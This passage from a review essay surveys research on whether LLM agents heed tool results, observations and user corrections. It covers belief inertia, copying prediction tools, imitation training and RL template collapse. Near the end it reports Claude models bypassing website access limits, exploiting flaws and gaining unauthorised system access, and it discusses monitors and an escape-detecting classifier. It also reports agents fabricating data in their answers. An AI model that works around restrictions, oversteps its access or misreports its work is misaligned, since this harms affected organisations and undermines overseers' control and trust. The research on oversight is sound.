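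Bayes' rule shows roughly how much trust this implies. An agent that starts out 95% sure has odds of 19 to 1. Falling to 14% means odds of about 1 to 6, so the report must have cut the odds by a factor of about 115. That would be justified only if the detector missed fewer than one in 115 of the objects in front of it, and the model had no information that its detector was that good.

*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a true result can also make a model's answer worse. One multiple-choice question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. Both 98,770 and the expression C(85,3) are correct, and one option combined them. Without tools, the model gave this option a probability of 0.99. With Python, it confirmed that the two were equal but switched to the option that gave only the number, on the grounds that a single value was more direct.

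The researchers model such changes with three quantities. The model's confidence in the correct answer is p before it uses the tool, and q is the confidence that the tool's evidence would support. The authority given to the tool is λ, between 0 and 1. The revised confidence r then satisfies

logit(r) = logit(p) + λ(logit(q) − logit(p)),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). With p = 0.95, q = 0.70 and λ = 0.5, confidence in the correct answer falls to 0.87. If p is at least as high as the support the tool provides on average, measured on the same logit scale, the best value of λ is zero.

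The main model tested switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 15.2% of the steps where p was higher than the estimated support from the tool, and in 0.5% of the others. Some of this difference is expected, because a very confident model has more room to lose confidence. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the changes in confidence among questions of similar difficulty from the same dataset. Confidence in the correct answer fell from above one half to below it in 10.2% of the shuffled cases, compared with 15.3% of the real ones.

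The rule that a confident model should give the tool no authority depends on the equation averaging the tool's evidence with the model's own belief. If the evidence is independent and favours the right answer by 7 to 3, Bayes' rule instead multiplies the odds, raising them from 19 to 1 to about 44 to 1, or 98% confidence. An agent also can't apply the rule directly, because p is its confidence in the correct answer, and it doesn't know which answer is correct. If it ignored the tool whenever it was confident, it would also keep its confident mistakes.

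How a prompt presents evidence strongly affects whether models change their answers. Zhao and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly and confidently without tools but got wrong when using them, and inserted the same misleading clue, word for word, into several prompts. On average, models switched to another answer 69.2% of the time when the prompt presented the clue as part of a reflection, 49.8% when it presented the clue as coming from a tool, and 19.1% when it attributed the clue to a tool but limited its authority.

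Too much trust in tools doesn't explain all the errors, though. People reviewed 240 tool-assisted runs that ended in a wrong answer. In the largest group, 34.6% of the runs, the model had taken in evidence that contradicted its answer but gave that answer anyway.

### Copying a prediction tool

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, studied an agent that sorts scientific papers into 40 subject areas. Its tool is a graph neural network, a separate model that predicts a paper's subject from the papers linked to it by citation. The tool is often wrong. It also returns an anomaly score meant to flag doubtful predictions.

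With the largest language model tested (7 billion parameters), the agent's answer matched the tool's prediction in 97.6 to 99.2% of cases, depending on how similar a paper was to its neighbours. In 83% of cases the agent made exactly one call and never requested the anomaly score. Average agreement rose from 60% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 97% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 98% with the largest. These models are small and old by the standards of December 2026, so the trend may not hold for current agents.

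Copying the tool, which Wang and Vemuri call blind deference, was a good policy. The 7-billion-parameter model was right about 16 to 42% of the time by itself and 29 to 71% of the time when it copied the tool. They estimate that deference loses 12 to 22 percentage points of accuracy, but this compares the agent with an ideal selector that always picks a correct answer when any of the methods produces one, which no real agent could do without knowing the answers.

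One of those methods was to look up the subjects of neighbouring papers. For papers similar to their neighbours, the lookup scored 81%, compared with the network's 71%. The study criticises the agent for deferring to the network despite this better alternative, but the experiment assigned the lookup to a separate agent.

The researchers also tried to write rules for when to distrust the network, using signs such as its confidence and disagreement among neighbours. The best rules closed at most a third of the gap to the ideal selector, so an agent would have had trouble knowing when to disagree with the network even if it had tried. None of the rules used the anomaly score, so it is unclear whether checking it would have helped.

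### When a reliable tool stops working

A tool can also be reliable at first and become unreliable later. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a psychology test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agents handled 90 scheduling requests in a row with three groups of equivalent tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without notice at set points. Calls to the other groups returned only a failure message, so these tools gave no false information. The agent had to infer from the failures that its old choice no longer worked.

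Ye saved each session just before a change and continued it in several ways, including one with no change. The table compares the no-change version with one that switches to a group that had never worked before. A request counts as completed if the agent calls the working group at least once, along with any supporting tools it needs.

| Model | Requests completed, no change | Requests completed after the switch | Set-shifting accuracy, normal → with added instructions |
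|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 → 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 → 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 → 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 → 0.32 |

After the switch, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never called the working group in 57% of its turns. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to settle on one group early in a session and keep using it, whether or not it worked. The open-loop description predicts this behaviour, which occurred even though the failure messages were explicit. An agent that recovers well from a single error may therefore still fail to learn from repeated ones.

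GPT-5.5 completed most requests by calling several groups each time. It repeated the same set of groups throughout a period in only 9% of periods, compared with 50 to 66% for the other models. Its set-shifting accuracy is still among the lowest, because that score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group in each period. An agent that always calls one working and one failing group scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 over three periods, even if it completes every request.

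The added instructions told agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then followed the changes closely, so they had already been able to use the failure messages. The other two models hardly improved.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

Suppose a question asks which of two bridges opened first. The first opened in 1932 and the second in 1940, but the experimenter makes the search tool return 1952 for the first. Three agents all give the right answer. One already knew the answer and ignored the date. Another rightly suspected that 1952 was wrong and discounted it. The third believed 1952 until a later search for the second bridge turned up a page with the correct dates for both. A test that only compares scores with and without the false date can't distinguish these cases.

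Three additional measurements would separate them:

| Measurement | Neglect | Justified distrust | Recovery by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if the agent has to give one straight after the false date | Right | Usually right, with less confidence | Wrong |
| Next action, compared with runs that show the true date | No different | More often a check of the date | Little different |
| Answer when a trustworthy source supports the other bridge | Stays the same | Changes | Changes |

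Liu and colleagues used the first measurement, which can also reveal a belief that gets worse and then recovers, a change that the final answer alone would not show. The second requires restarting many runs from the same point. The third is the reversal that Zhang and Li applied to gene data. It is the most important for distinguishing neglect from distrust, because an agent that doubted one suspicious date should still accept good evidence. Asking the agent the question without any tools would show whether it could have known the answer beforehand.

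*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) restarts runs in this way. It leaves the environment unchanged and shows the agent a current, outdated or empty observation. From the same point, some runs continue as normal, while others fetch a fresh observation or reconsider the plan. Comparing these paired runs reveals harm that an average can hide. If fetching a fresh observation turns ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures, the success rate stays the same.

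A wrong answer after a false result is also ambiguous, because the agent may have trusted the result too much or had no way to discover the truth. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found that damage to tool output lowered every model's score more than damage to the tool's interface, the tool's execution or the user's request. In its hardest category, the researchers removed evidence from tool results, then checked whether the right answer could still be recovered. At least one model solved about half of the tasks with light or medium damage but only 2.1% of those with heavy damage. Most failures under heavy damage probably provide little evidence about trust, because the information the agent needed was gone.

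## How training can weaken the link between observation and action

Training may cause an agent to overlook good evidence. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang and colleagues compared agents with and without training in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. They looked for **observational neglect**, in which an agent receives a piece of information and then reasons as if it had not. For example, an agent might see a knife on the table and keep searching for one.

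| Agent | Successful runs with neglect | Failed runs with neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 10% | 20% |
| After supervised fine-tuning, which imitates expert runs | 7% | 77% |
| After reinforcement learning, which rewards success | 7% | 70% |

The rise from 20% to 77% doesn't by itself mean that training made agents neglectful. An untuned model can fail before it finds anything to overlook, for example by issuing commands the game doesn't accept. Failed runs also tend to be longer, which gives an agent more chances to overlook something.

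The share of all runs is a fairer comparison. For the untuned agent, it must lie between 10 and 20%, whatever its failure rate. For the trained agents, it depends on the failure rate f:

- after supervised fine-tuning, 0.07 + 0.70f
- after reinforcement learning, 0.07 + 0.63f

On tasks like those in its training, the study's 3-billion-parameter model failed 34% of the time after fine-tuning and 16% after the better of two forms of reinforcement learning. If the table's figures came from that model, about 31% of all its runs contained neglect after fine-tuning and about 17% after reinforcement learning. On less familiar tasks, where it failed more often, the estimates are 42% and 25%. Imitation therefore probably increased neglect, and reinforcement learning seems to have reversed much of the increase.

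### A wrong expectation that survives the observation

In the 100 cases of neglect that Wang and colleagues probed, the agents formed a wrong belief after acting and kept it when an observation refuted it. Wang and colleagues call this **belief inertia**.

Two checks support this interpretation. In 100 sampled cases, the probe's output matched the agent's next written thought 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes". The inertia also persisted in 95% of the cases when the researchers cut the history to the last two turns to keep the new observation from getting lost in a long prompt.

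However, the team chose cases in which the agent later ignored the result, and a wrong belief is especially likely in those cases. The probe results therefore show how the lapse unfolds but don't prove that the belief caused it.

The causal evidence is that giving agents a true description of the household corrected their beliefs and raised their success rate. This worked both for agents trained by imitation and for those trained by reinforcement learning, though the description may have worked partly as a reminder.

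### Estimate, Verify, Update

The paper's remedy, **Estimate-Verify-Update**, has the agent write three short notes before each action. The agent states what it expected its last action to reveal, compares this with what the game returned, and updates a summary of the situation, which replaces most of the history in the prompt. In the paper's example, an agent goes to a coffee table to look for a knife, notes that the reply lists one, and adds the knife's location to its summary.

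The table gives success rates on unfamiliar tasks, without and with the remedy. VirtualHome is another household simulator, and ScienceWorld is the text game about simple science experiments.

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted in *ReAct* style | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| 3-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
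| Same model, reinforcement learning | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

The trained agents had learned to write the notes, whereas DeepSeek V3.2, a far larger model, was only prompted to write them. Across familiar and unfamiliar tasks combined, the average gain was 10.4 points for the trained agents and 3.3 points for the prompted ones.

These gains may not come from comparing an expectation with a result. According to the paper's formulas, the prompt already contains the new observation when the model writes its estimate, so the estimate is not a real prediction.

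The summary may matter more. Wang and colleagues also tested MEM1, an earlier method that summarises the history without the other two notes, and it succeeded on 64.9% of the unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. If MEM1 ran on the same model trained with reinforcement learning, summarising accounts for about two thirds of the rise from 52.8% to 70.8%. Cutting the history hardly reduced belief inertia, so a summary may help in some way other than shortening the history, such as by recording which places the agent has already searched.

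Extra writing alone probably doesn't explain the gains from Estimate-Verify-Update. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote more when it reflected several times before acting than when it used Estimate-Verify-Update, but it succeeded less often (46.3% against 49.8%).

### Why imitation can teach a script

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives an expert's run up to some point and learns to predict the expert's next action. Researchers in driving and robotics have long known that this can produce a model that predicts the expert's actions well but acts badly.

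*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of a good driver, the light predicts braking very well, so a model trained on them can learn to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian steps into the road. The model does well on other recordings of the same driver. When it drives the car itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so a model that relies on the light won't brake for the pedestrian.

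de Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to what a model could see in control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, this made the model better at predicting the expert's moves and worse at playing. They also cite a driving experiment in which access to the car's past positions improved the model's predictions but almost doubled its average number of collisions, from 3.38 to 6.49. These are interventions, because the compared models differed only in what they could see.

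Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that many such failures may come from copying the last action. In a recording of a car that waits at a red light and then drives off, a model that always repeats the previous action makes only one mistake, when the light changes. If that model drove the car, it would wait at the light forever. In six simulated control tasks, the trained models' actions were easier to predict from their own past actions than the expert's were. Models with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward, although this is only a correlation.

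Wen and colleagues expect the problem when an expert's successive actions are closely related and the model can recover the earlier ones from its input. A language model agent can always recover its earlier actions because its history lists them. Its successive actions are also often closely related, though they usually follow a routine rather than repeat. For example, an agent looks around after entering a room and runs the tests after editing a file.

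A simple calculation shows why surprises matter in the training data. Assume that each result either fits the plan, so that the expert takes the expected next step, or calls for one particular alternative. If a fraction s of results are surprising, a model that never reads them can do no better than give the alternative a probability of s at every step. By reading the results, it would improve its predictions by

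H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

bits per step. With a surprise at one step in five, reading is worth 0.72 bits per step. With a surprise at one step in 50, it is worth only 0.14 bits. Training still favours the model that reads, but the incentive is about a fifth as large.

Developers can make surprises rarer still if they keep only the shortest successful runs as examples, as Engländer and colleagues did.

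Expert runs also contain only the results of the expert's own actions. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) points out that the model never observes the results of other actions, which limits its ability to recover from its own errors. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) proposes having the student model start a run and a stronger model take over at a random step, so that the training examples show an expert continuing from the student's mistakes.

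Researchers disagree about what to call the underlying problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions an earlier study that rejected causal confusion as the explanation and attributed the problem to the difference between the situations in the expert's runs and those the model's own actions lead to. The 2026 paper describes the problem as unsolved under either name, because nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works for another.

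### Repeating a command that has just failed

The driving and control models were small networks that learned only from demonstrations, while a language model has already learned a great deal about error messages before fine-tuning. In *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), Zhang, Makhija and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 runs of command-line work by DeepSeek-V3.2 and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They counted how often the agent responded to an error by repeating exactly the same command.

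In some versions, the model also learned to predict the text of each observation. Two further versions of this training replaced the observations, one with observations from other runs and the other with unrelated computer logs.

| Training | Same command again after an error | Tasks solved on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 2.7% |
| Imitation of actions | 55.5% | 9.2% |
| Imitation of actions, prediction of observations | 51.9% | 7.9% |
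| Same, with observations from other runs | 75.9% | 3.7% |
| Same, with unrelated logs | 42.6% | 7.9% |
| Imitation of actions, then reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 12.3% |

Imitation training more than tripled the success rate but made the agent more likely to repeat a failed command. Repeating a command sometimes makes sense, for instance after a timeout, but probably not after half of all errors.

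Replacing the observations in the training data with ones from other runs raised the repeat rate from 51.9% to 75.9%. Training on results unrelated to the actions can therefore make an agent respond less to its own results. The agent trained this way also made more errors per run and solved fewer tasks, so some of the increase may be because it was worse overall.

The unrelated logs did not cause this harm. Zhang and colleagues describe them as clearly distinguishable, so the model may not have applied what it learned from them to ordinary terminal output. But an observation from another run looks like a plausible result of the command. Similarly, when the image agents were tested, Qwen3-VL-8B did better with black images than with plausible crops of the wrong place.

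Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the repeated commands, which counts against any general claim that training makes agents less responsive. But an agent could also avoid repeats by following a rule against sending the same command twice, without reading the error message.

### Reasoning that stops depending on the input

Reinforcement learning can also produce reasoning that has little to do with the situation. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained small models that write out their reasoning before acting in puzzles, mathematics problems and other tasks. During training, the reasoning often stayed varied in its wording but became much the same for every input, which the paper calls **template collapse**. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a model might keep saying in new words that it will plan carefully, without mentioning where the boxes are.

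Developers often monitor the variety of a model's reasoning with entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is. If X is the input and Z is the reasoning, the total entropy has two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

H(Z | X) measures how much the model's reasoning varies when it gets the same input several times. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much one can tell about the input from the reasoning. In template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls, so a developer who monitors only H(Z | X) would not notice the problem.

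Mutual information is hard to calculate for long texts, so *RAGEN-2* estimates it with a matching test. For each piece of reasoning, the researchers calculate the probability that the model would write it in response to each input in the batch. The reasoning counts as a match if the input that actually produced it gives the highest probability. With 64 inputs, reasoning that fitted all of them equally well would match by chance 1 time in 64, or about 1.6%. Reasoning closely tied to its own input would match nearly every time.

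In a typical training run, the matching score fell before the success rate did, while H(Z | X) remained high. But "collapse" is too strong a word for some runs. In one set of Sokoban experiments, a model with ordinary training still matched 54% of its reasoning when its success rate peaked.

The test also does not measure whether an agent's actions depend on its observations. The input includes the agent's earlier actions and reasoning, so a match can occur because the agent is continuing its own remarks. The test also considers only the written reasoning, so it could miss an agent that writes boilerplate but still chooses a different move for each puzzle. The simulated home robots similarly used planted clues that they rarely mentioned. A more direct test would swap an observation and check whether the next action changes.

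### When every attempt earns the same reward

*RAGEN-2* traces template collapse to tasks where rewards hardly vary between attempts. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that task, and training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of 0.5 and each failure has an advantage of −0.5. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no guidance.

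Training usually includes two other terms that don't depend on the reward. One keeps the model close to its starting point, and the other encourages variety. The paper derives a limit on the part of the update that comes from rewards,

size of the reward-driven update ≤ C × √(variance of the rewards for that task),

where C is a constant. When the variance is small, the other two terms can dominate. They act on every input alike, so the paper argues that they gradually remove the differences between the model's reasoning on different inputs.

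This argument is more convincing for the variety term than for the term that keeps the model close to the original. If the original model's reasoning depended on its input, staying close to that model should preserve the dependence, as an appendix to the paper also argues. A simpler explanation may be that boilerplate that happens to succeed earns the same reward as reasoning based on the input. Wang and colleagues suspected the same weakness in the training of image agents.

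The researchers tested their explanation by training four copies of a model on Sokoban. At each training step, each copy learned from only a quarter of the puzzles, chosen by how much their rewards varied.

| Puzzles used for training | Puzzles solved | Estimate of mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
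| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

This intervention changes more than the variance of the rewards. The model often either always fails or always solves puzzles whose rewards hardly vary, so the copies trained on them also had less to learn from.

The remedy is to skip such tasks. At each step, the researchers rank the tasks by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 90% of the total. If the variances were 5, 4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, only the first two tasks would remain. For the main 3-billion-parameter model, this filter raised the success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake, a navigation game. It made almost no difference on two kinds of mathematics problem that the model already solved more than 90% of the time. The average success rate across tasks rose for every algorithm and model tested, although a few individual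 results fell slightly.

Filtering may help simply because it removes tasks that teach the model nothing. In several experiments, success and mutual information moved in opposite directions. When the researchers kept all the Sokoban puzzles but used only the best and worst attempts at each, success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while estimated mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20. In another comparison, the model trained with the most successful version of the filter solved 45% of the puzzles and had a matching score of 36%, while the model trained with a filter based on reasoning length solved 16% and had a matching score of 91%.

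Across runs with different settings, mutual information had a correlation of 0.39 with success, while measures of entropy had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information is therefore the better warning sign. But the different settings could affect success directly, so the correlation doesn't show that reasoning tied to the input causes success.

### Training the model to predict its observations

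In standard fine-tuning on agent runs, the observations are part of the context, but the model learns to predict only the actions. **ActObs**, the method in *Don't Mask the Environment*, trains it to predict both. If A is the set of action tokens (fragments of text) in a run and O is the set of observation tokens, the quantity to minimise is

L = −(Σ_A log p + λ Σ_O log p) / (|A| + λ|O|),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each correct token. Setting λ to 0 gives standard fine-tuning, and ActObs sets it to 1. The idea is that a model can predict what a command will print only if it represents what the command does.

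Standard fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting terminal output than it was before fine-tuning, while ActObs prevented this decline. The two versions were trained on the same runs and differed only in which tokens counted towards the training loss L, so the comparison is good causal evidence that training a model only to imitate actions can erode its knowledge of what those actions do. The comparison doesn't show that the model made less use of the observations it received.

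Zhang and colleagues then trained both versions with the same reinforcement learning, which did not include predicting observations. The table compares standard fine-tuning with ActObs after this training.

| Test | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, one attempt | 5.6% → 7.2% | 12.3% → 11.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, at least one success in 16 attempts | 18.0% → 19.1% | 23.6% → 27.0% |
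| Code-editing tasks, one attempt | 9.7% → 13.9% | 12.7% → 14.2% |

Before reinforcement learning, ActObs had no clear advantage on Terminal-Bench, and the larger model was slightly behind. After it, the larger ActObs model was less reliable on a single attempt but solved 24 of the 89 tasks at least once, compared with 21 for standard fine-tuning. The paper's error estimates cover chance differences between attempts but not between training runs, so the three-task gap could be partly luck.

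The researchers attribute the wider coverage to exploration. After reinforcement learning, the ActObs model spread its probability over more options, mainly in the later parts of a command, such as settings and file paths. Making the other model's choices equally random did not close the gap. The order of training also mattered, as a model trained first on observations and then on actions solved only 21 tasks.

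In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine that needed more memory than the default. The machine's log was empty after the first attempt, so the agent knew that the launch had failed but not why. The successful ActObs run succeeded through repeated attempts rather than closer reading of the output, trying different settings, including 128, 512 and 1,024 megabytes of memory, until a launch worked. In another task, however, it read a series of different Git errors and changed tactics each time.

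The evidence that ActObs strengthens the response to observations is mixed. After reinforcement learning, both versions repeated a failed command less than 1% of the time, so ActObs showed no advantage on that measure.

*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found a benefit from predicting observations, using a different kind of training. A teacher copy of the model sees the result of an action, and a student copy learns from the teacher's revised probabilities for that action. This alone brought only modest gains. The paper's method, which adds the prediction of results, outperformed an earlier method of this kind by 6.4 points on τ-bench's retail tasks and 10.7 points on AppWorld. These are also success rates, so they don't show whether the agents relied more on what they observed.

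### Whether the results apply to frontier models

These teams trained small models. The household agents had 1.7 or 3 billion parameters, the terminal agents had 4 or 8 billion, and nearly all the models in *RAGEN-2* had 7 billion or fewer. Frontier models are much larger and probably learn from a far wider range of tasks, including some long enough to contain many surprises. By the calculation above, this training should give them a stronger incentive to read their observations.

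Some of the mechanisms don't depend on model size. If every attempt at a task earns the same reward, comparing the attempts gives a large model no more guidance than a small one. In *RAGEN-2*, the average gain from filtering was 5.5 points for the smallest model and 4.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, but it didn't decline steadily between those sizes. By contrast, Estimate-Verify-Update improved the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 by an average of only 1.9 points in its *ReAct* form. However, that agent wasn't trained on household tasks, so we can't tell from this result whether such training would make a large model more likely to ignore its observations.

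Frontier agents sometimes fail to follow their observations. When Zhang and Li reversed the gene data, Claude and GPT agents kept the familiar answer. Hiding the gene names largely solved the problem, which suggests that the agents were relying on prior knowledge about particular genes. If predictable runs had taught them a general habit of ignoring results, the problem should have persisted with the names hidden.

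Interventions on small models show that changing the training data or objective can change how an agent responds to errors and how well it predicts results. There is less direct evidence that language model agents neglect their observations because expert runs contain too few surprises. That claim rests mainly on theory, on the driving and control experiments, and on comparisons of agents that also differ in other ways.

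A developer could test that claim by fine-tuning two copies of a large model on the same number of runs, with frequent surprises in one set and almost none in the other. The developer could then swap single observations and compare how often each copy changed its actions. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a frontier model. More surprises may not be enough, because Engländer and colleagues removed and restored files during some of their training runs, and this did not make agents more likely to open planted solutions.

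## What this means for reliability and human oversight

A supervisor can stop an agent by having the scaffold end the run or refuse an action, which works whatever the model writes next. Most other ways of steering an agent require the model to read a message and act on it. Stop orders, user corrections, refused permissions and website warnings all reach the model as text in its history, alongside file listings and search results. An agent that overlooks useful information could overlook these too.

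How well agents use information probably depends on who sends it, since Engländer and colleagues' agent made better use of a solution when it came in the user's prompt. So we can't use tests with planted files to estimate how often agents ignore their users.

### Agents interrupted partway through a task

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents running on six models during 165 web tasks, such as shopping and finding routes on a map. Each agent began with a request that was incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive. A later message from the user added the missing detail, corrected the mistake or withdrew the extra condition. The message arrived after 60% of the number of actions the agent had taken in an uninterrupted run. In the comparison runs, the agent never got the message, but the grader still marked it against the final request.

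| Model | Detail added: success without → with the message | Detail corrected | Detail withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

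These percentages follow from the paper's counts of paired runs. Two of its captions swap the success and failure labels, so the table uses those from the main text, which fit the paper's other results.

Corrections give the clearest evidence that the agents used the messages. Without the message, the agents almost never satisfied the corrected request, so nearly all their successes with the message depended on what the user wrote. Withdrawals are less informative because an agent that still meets the withdrawn condition may also satisfy the final request.

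Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 46% of the runs with a correction, but the interruption may not have caused all these failures. Web tasks are already hard, and the experiment had no runs in which the agent received the complete request at the start. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a separate study with almost the same title, made that comparison for changes that arrive before the agent acts. Across eight models, significantly fewer solutions were fully correct when the request changed over a conversation than when the user stated it all at once. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as conversations contained more outdated and withdrawn information. Keeping an explicit list of the requirements still in force raised the score on a general test set from 0.367 to 0.467.

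In one of Zou and colleagues' tasks, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it replaced the starting point and recalculated the routes before answering. Zou and colleagues note that an agent may acknowledge a message and still fail to act on it, so a reply of "understood" isn't proof to a supervisor that the plan has changed.

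The paper also compares messages sent at four points in a task. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. The paper reports that smaller models did worse with late messages, but its table gives identical results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at three of the four points, on every website. This looks like a copying error, so the claim about smaller models needs checking.

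None of Zou and colleagues' messages told an agent to stop. A stop order requires no new plan, so it may be easier to follow than a correction. But the agent would have to leave its task unfinished, which the corrections never required. Stopping at once can also be unsafe, for example if the agent has just decrypted customer records into a file that other people can read.

### Duties that an agent leaves undone

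Deleting that file is an example of what *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* calls an **obligation**, a safety-critical action that the agent must take but has not yet taken. In one real run, an agent added a "remember me" option to a backup program's login system. Its tests passed, but the server would still accept login sessions that should have expired.

To find out how common this is, the researchers examined code that two agents wrote for real software projects and that passed functional tests. When the code failed the security tests, GPT-5.6-Sol read the trajectory and classified the cause. With GLM-5.3, 56.92% of the runs contained an unfulfilled obligation and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. Some runs contained both.

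The line between the two categories is not always clear. Releasing a login system that never ends old sessions could count as a forbidden action or as a missing check. Still, a monitor that looks only for forbidden commands would probably miss many of these problems.

The researchers then tested whether models could find unfulfilled obligations by reading a run's trajectory. They used 120 runs with at least one unfulfilled obligation and 120 with none. The best of 14 existing models found 48.97% of the obligations, and no model gave a complete and correct list for more than 10.00% of the runs that had them. On average, five of the stronger models found 43% of the obligations when at most four actions followed the earliest obligation, but 25% when more than 16 actions followed it.

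This suggests that monitors lose track of obligations that arose long ago. But in runs with several obligations, the first also tends to arise earlier, and the models found a smaller share when there were more to find. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of elapsed time from the effect of the number of obligations.

A further experiment tested how the agent itself responds to a message about its obligations. Each time an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B first tried to finish one of 186 coding tasks, the researchers saved its state and continued from there in several ways:

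| Message to the agent | Code works | Code works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 6.5% |
| A general reminder to check for safety problems | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| A list of obligations from Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| A list from a small model trained to find obligations | 26.9% | 15.1% |

Because every version started from the same state, the message probably caused the difference. The agent responded much more to a list of specific problems than to a general reminder, as in the earlier experiment where software flagged suspicious tool results. Even with the best list, only 16 of the 39 solutions that originally worked but were insecure became secure, while 20 stayed insecure and 3 stopped working.

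### When an agent works around a restriction

An agent can respond closely to its observations and still act unsafely. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form and got around limits on access to data. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

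When Claude worked around a restriction, it changed its approach because of what it had observed. An agent following a fixed script would have repeated the blocked request or gone on to its next step. The planted-solution experiments tested for this kind of flexibility, and agents seldom showed it. A test that checks only whether an observation changes the next action would count a workaround as a success, so a supervisor also needs to check whether the change was right.

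Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

Anthropic later edited a transcript to give stronger signs that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that the risk of real harm was higher, but it still took offensive actions. In some of the original incidents, however, the models tried to stop the task. Anthropic considers such offensive actions unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

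For high-stakes actions, a supervisor therefore needs controls that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier may miss an attempt, but the agent can't bypass it just by ignoring a message.

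### Reports of work done

A user often sees only an agent's final message, which can look the same whether or not the agent used its tools. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates three ways such a message can go wrong. The model may skip a tool it needs, call the tool but ignore the result, or call the tool and add invented data.

The benchmark has 750 tasks that need a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each tool returns a value that differs from what a model would probably remember. The model first decides whether to call the tool and then writes its answer with no further calls. Nineteen models completed the test, including these four:

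| Model | Used the result properly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
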